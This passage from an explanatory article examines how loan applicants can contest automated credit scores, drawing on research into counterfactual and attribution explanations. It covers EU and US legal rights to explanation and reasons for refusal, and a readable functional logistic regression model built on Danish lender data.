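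Freiesleben and colleagues prove these results for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. The proofs don't cover ordinary Shapley values, but the researchers expect other explanation methods to have the same limitation. The example with real risks of 8% and 20% suggests they are right.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a different objection, that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model and not the model itself. This is a fair criticism of LIME, which fits a simpler model, but it is less convincing for the invented applicant, whose Shapley values come directly from the model's estimates.

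Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that lets companies comply on paper without helping anybody. Górski wants lenders to give a legal justification as well. For the invented applicant, this might include evidence that late payments combined with new debt predict default, and a reason for setting the limit at 10%.

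Even an applicant with good evidence may not be able to have a score corrected. LG Landshut (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that a score is a value judgement and by its nature cannot be "incorrect". On this view, the applicant could have a wrongly recorded late payment corrected, but could not demand a corrected score because the model had misjudged the risk.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

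Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The simplest is proof that the recorded data are wrong, such as a bank statement showing that the applicant paid September's bill on time. They recommend letting applicants submit a few altered histories to the model, so this applicant could confirm that the risk would fall to 7%.

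The applicant could also present relevant information that the model lacks, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender would have to judge how much the contract reduces the risk, because the model can't take it as input.

Finally, Freiesleben and colleagues suggest checking whether equally good models disagree. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as random starting values, so a lender could train 100 models in the same way and count how many would approve the loan. If 30 approve it and 70 refuse it, at least 30 models are wrong about this applicant, whichever decision is correct. They use the smaller share, here 30%, as a lower limit on the probability of error.

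The lower limit can mislead if the lender reports it alone. If 99 of 100 models approve the loan and the lender happened to use the one that refuses it, the refusal looks very doubtful, yet the lower limit is just 1%. The lender should also report which decision most of the models made.

### What an applicant needs to start a review

One reply to the argument about errors is that an applicant can contest a decision without proving it was wrong. The applicant only needs to know which data the bureau used and how those data affected the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly in CK's case, holding that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision.

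Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from weaker evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and should be enough to trigger a review. An attribution can help an applicant find the weaker kind. A payment history may contain hundreds of entries, and this applicant learns that two late payments and some new debt made the difference. If September's entry looks wrong, the applicant knows which bank statement to find.

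Telling applicants how their credit scores were reached works well for finding errors in the data. It doesn't work if the data are right but the model gives them the wrong weight, because an applicant can't tell whether a rise in borrowing should have counted for 5 points or only 1. Checking that requires repayment records for many similar borrowers, which a regulator could obtain but an applicant could not.

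Huang and Grote are pessimistic about the counterfactuals that companies usually provide. Counterfactuals meant to help applicants succeed next time have to concern things people can change, whereas discrimination complaints usually concern age, race or gender. A lender has little reason to volunteer a counterfactual that would help the applicant complain. Checking every combination of changes also becomes impractical, since ten attributes with one alternative value each give 1,023 altered versions of the applicant.

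They suggest letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. This would help if the model uses age directly, but much less if it infers gender from spending, because there would be no single entry to change.

### The EU's consumer credit rules and Article 86

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has given loan applicants another right to an explanation. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so applicants don't have to show that software made the decision alone. Górski explains that the lender must clearly describe the processing's logic, risks, significance and effect on the decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) also lists applicants' rights to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

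The directive also limits which data lenders may use. An assessment must rely on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. Late payments and existing debts would normally qualify, but a list of the applicant's friends probably would not.

These rights depend on national laws, which member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass. However, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) shows that a German parliamentary committee was still dealing with the bill in April 2026. Some refusals also fall outside the directive. CK's phone contract, for example, was probably not consumer credit, so a customer in the same position would still have to rely on the GDPR.

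Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but not fraud detection. Górski argues that Article 86 still doesn't apply to consumer credit, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

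Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025). Lenders may have longer to comply, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025, after the manual was published, to delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

Running an explanation method will not be enough to meet the AI Act's requirements. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes a gap between these methods, which explain algorithms, and the law, which uses explanations to hold organisations accountable and keep people in control.

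### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The lender would probably cite the invented applicant's late payments and recent increase in borrowing.

Feature attribution suits this kind of list, because the lender can rank the inputs and report those that raised the estimated risk most. But the applicant wouldn't learn how much each reason counted or what would have led to approval. The list also depends on the attribution method and the baseline input, as the conflicting explanations of students' grades showed.

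The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but withdrew it on 12 May 2025. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation, but lenders have lost official advice on how to meet it, such as whether they may choose a broad reason from a standard checklist when the model relied on something more specific.

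### A linear model of whole account histories

A lender could avoid some of these difficulties with a model that people can read directly. Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026), in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, built one with data from the Danish lender Nykredit. Lenders commonly reduce an account to monthly figures, which can hide signs of financial trouble. One borrower in the paper, who later defaulted, always had money at the end of the month, but fixed expenses used up much of it on the next banking day.

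The team kept the value for every banking day instead. They also aligned the calendars, so that payday at the end of the month falls at the same point in every borrower's history. The model is a logistic regression in which each variable has a curve of weights over time:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\alpha+\sum_j\int\beta_j(s)\,X_j(s)\,ds$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of default within a year, $X_j(s)$ is the value of variable $j$ at time $s$, $\beta_j(s)$ is its weight at that time, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The final model uses three variables: available funds, the amount of credit relative to those funds, and overdrafts relative to the credit limit.

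The curve for available funds is positive three months before the assessment, crosses zero about a month later and becomes increasingly negative. The model therefore responds to the trend as well as the amount. With invented weights, the calculation for two borrowers looks like this:

| | Three months ago | Two months ago | One month ago | Now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per 10,000 kroner | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | |
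| Funds rising | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | −2.0 |
| Funds falling | 70,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | −1.2 |

Both borrowers have 40,000 kroner now, but the odds of default are about 2.2 times higher for the one whose funds are falling ($e^{0.8}\approx2.2$).

On test data, the model reached an AUC of 0.8996, compared with 0.8902 for a standard logistic regression and 0.8940 for XGBoost. The difference from XGBoost was not statistically significant. The three models ranked in the same order on borrowers from 2021 to 2024.

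The comparison with XGBoost doesn't show that linear models can match complex ones in general, because XGBoost received only averages of month-end values. When Brunholm and colleagues limited their model to month-end values, its AUC fell to 0.8920, which was not significantly better than the standard regression's. Most of the improvement therefore came from the daily data, which might have helped XGBoost too. The researchers also didn't compare their model with networks that process whole event sequences.

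A linear model has the fixed weights that the German judges asked SCHUFA to explain. Suppose the invented applicant's bureau used a linear model in which each late payment or rise in borrowing doubles the odds of default. The applicant's starting odds are 1 to 49, a risk of 2%, and three doublings raise them to 8 to 49, a risk of 14%. The same rule applies to every applicant, so the bureau could publish it once.

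Explanations based on a curve of weights over time need more careful wording. A borrower who is told that having money three months ago raised their risk will be confused unless the lender adds that the model was measuring a decline in their funds.

Nykredit's data also cover only existing borrowers with at least a year of loan history, so the results don't show how well the method would work for new applicants. A readable model can still be wrong. If people with the invented applicant's history really default 8% of the time, the linear model's estimate of 14% leads to the same mistaken refusal, even though the explanation of that refusal is accurate.
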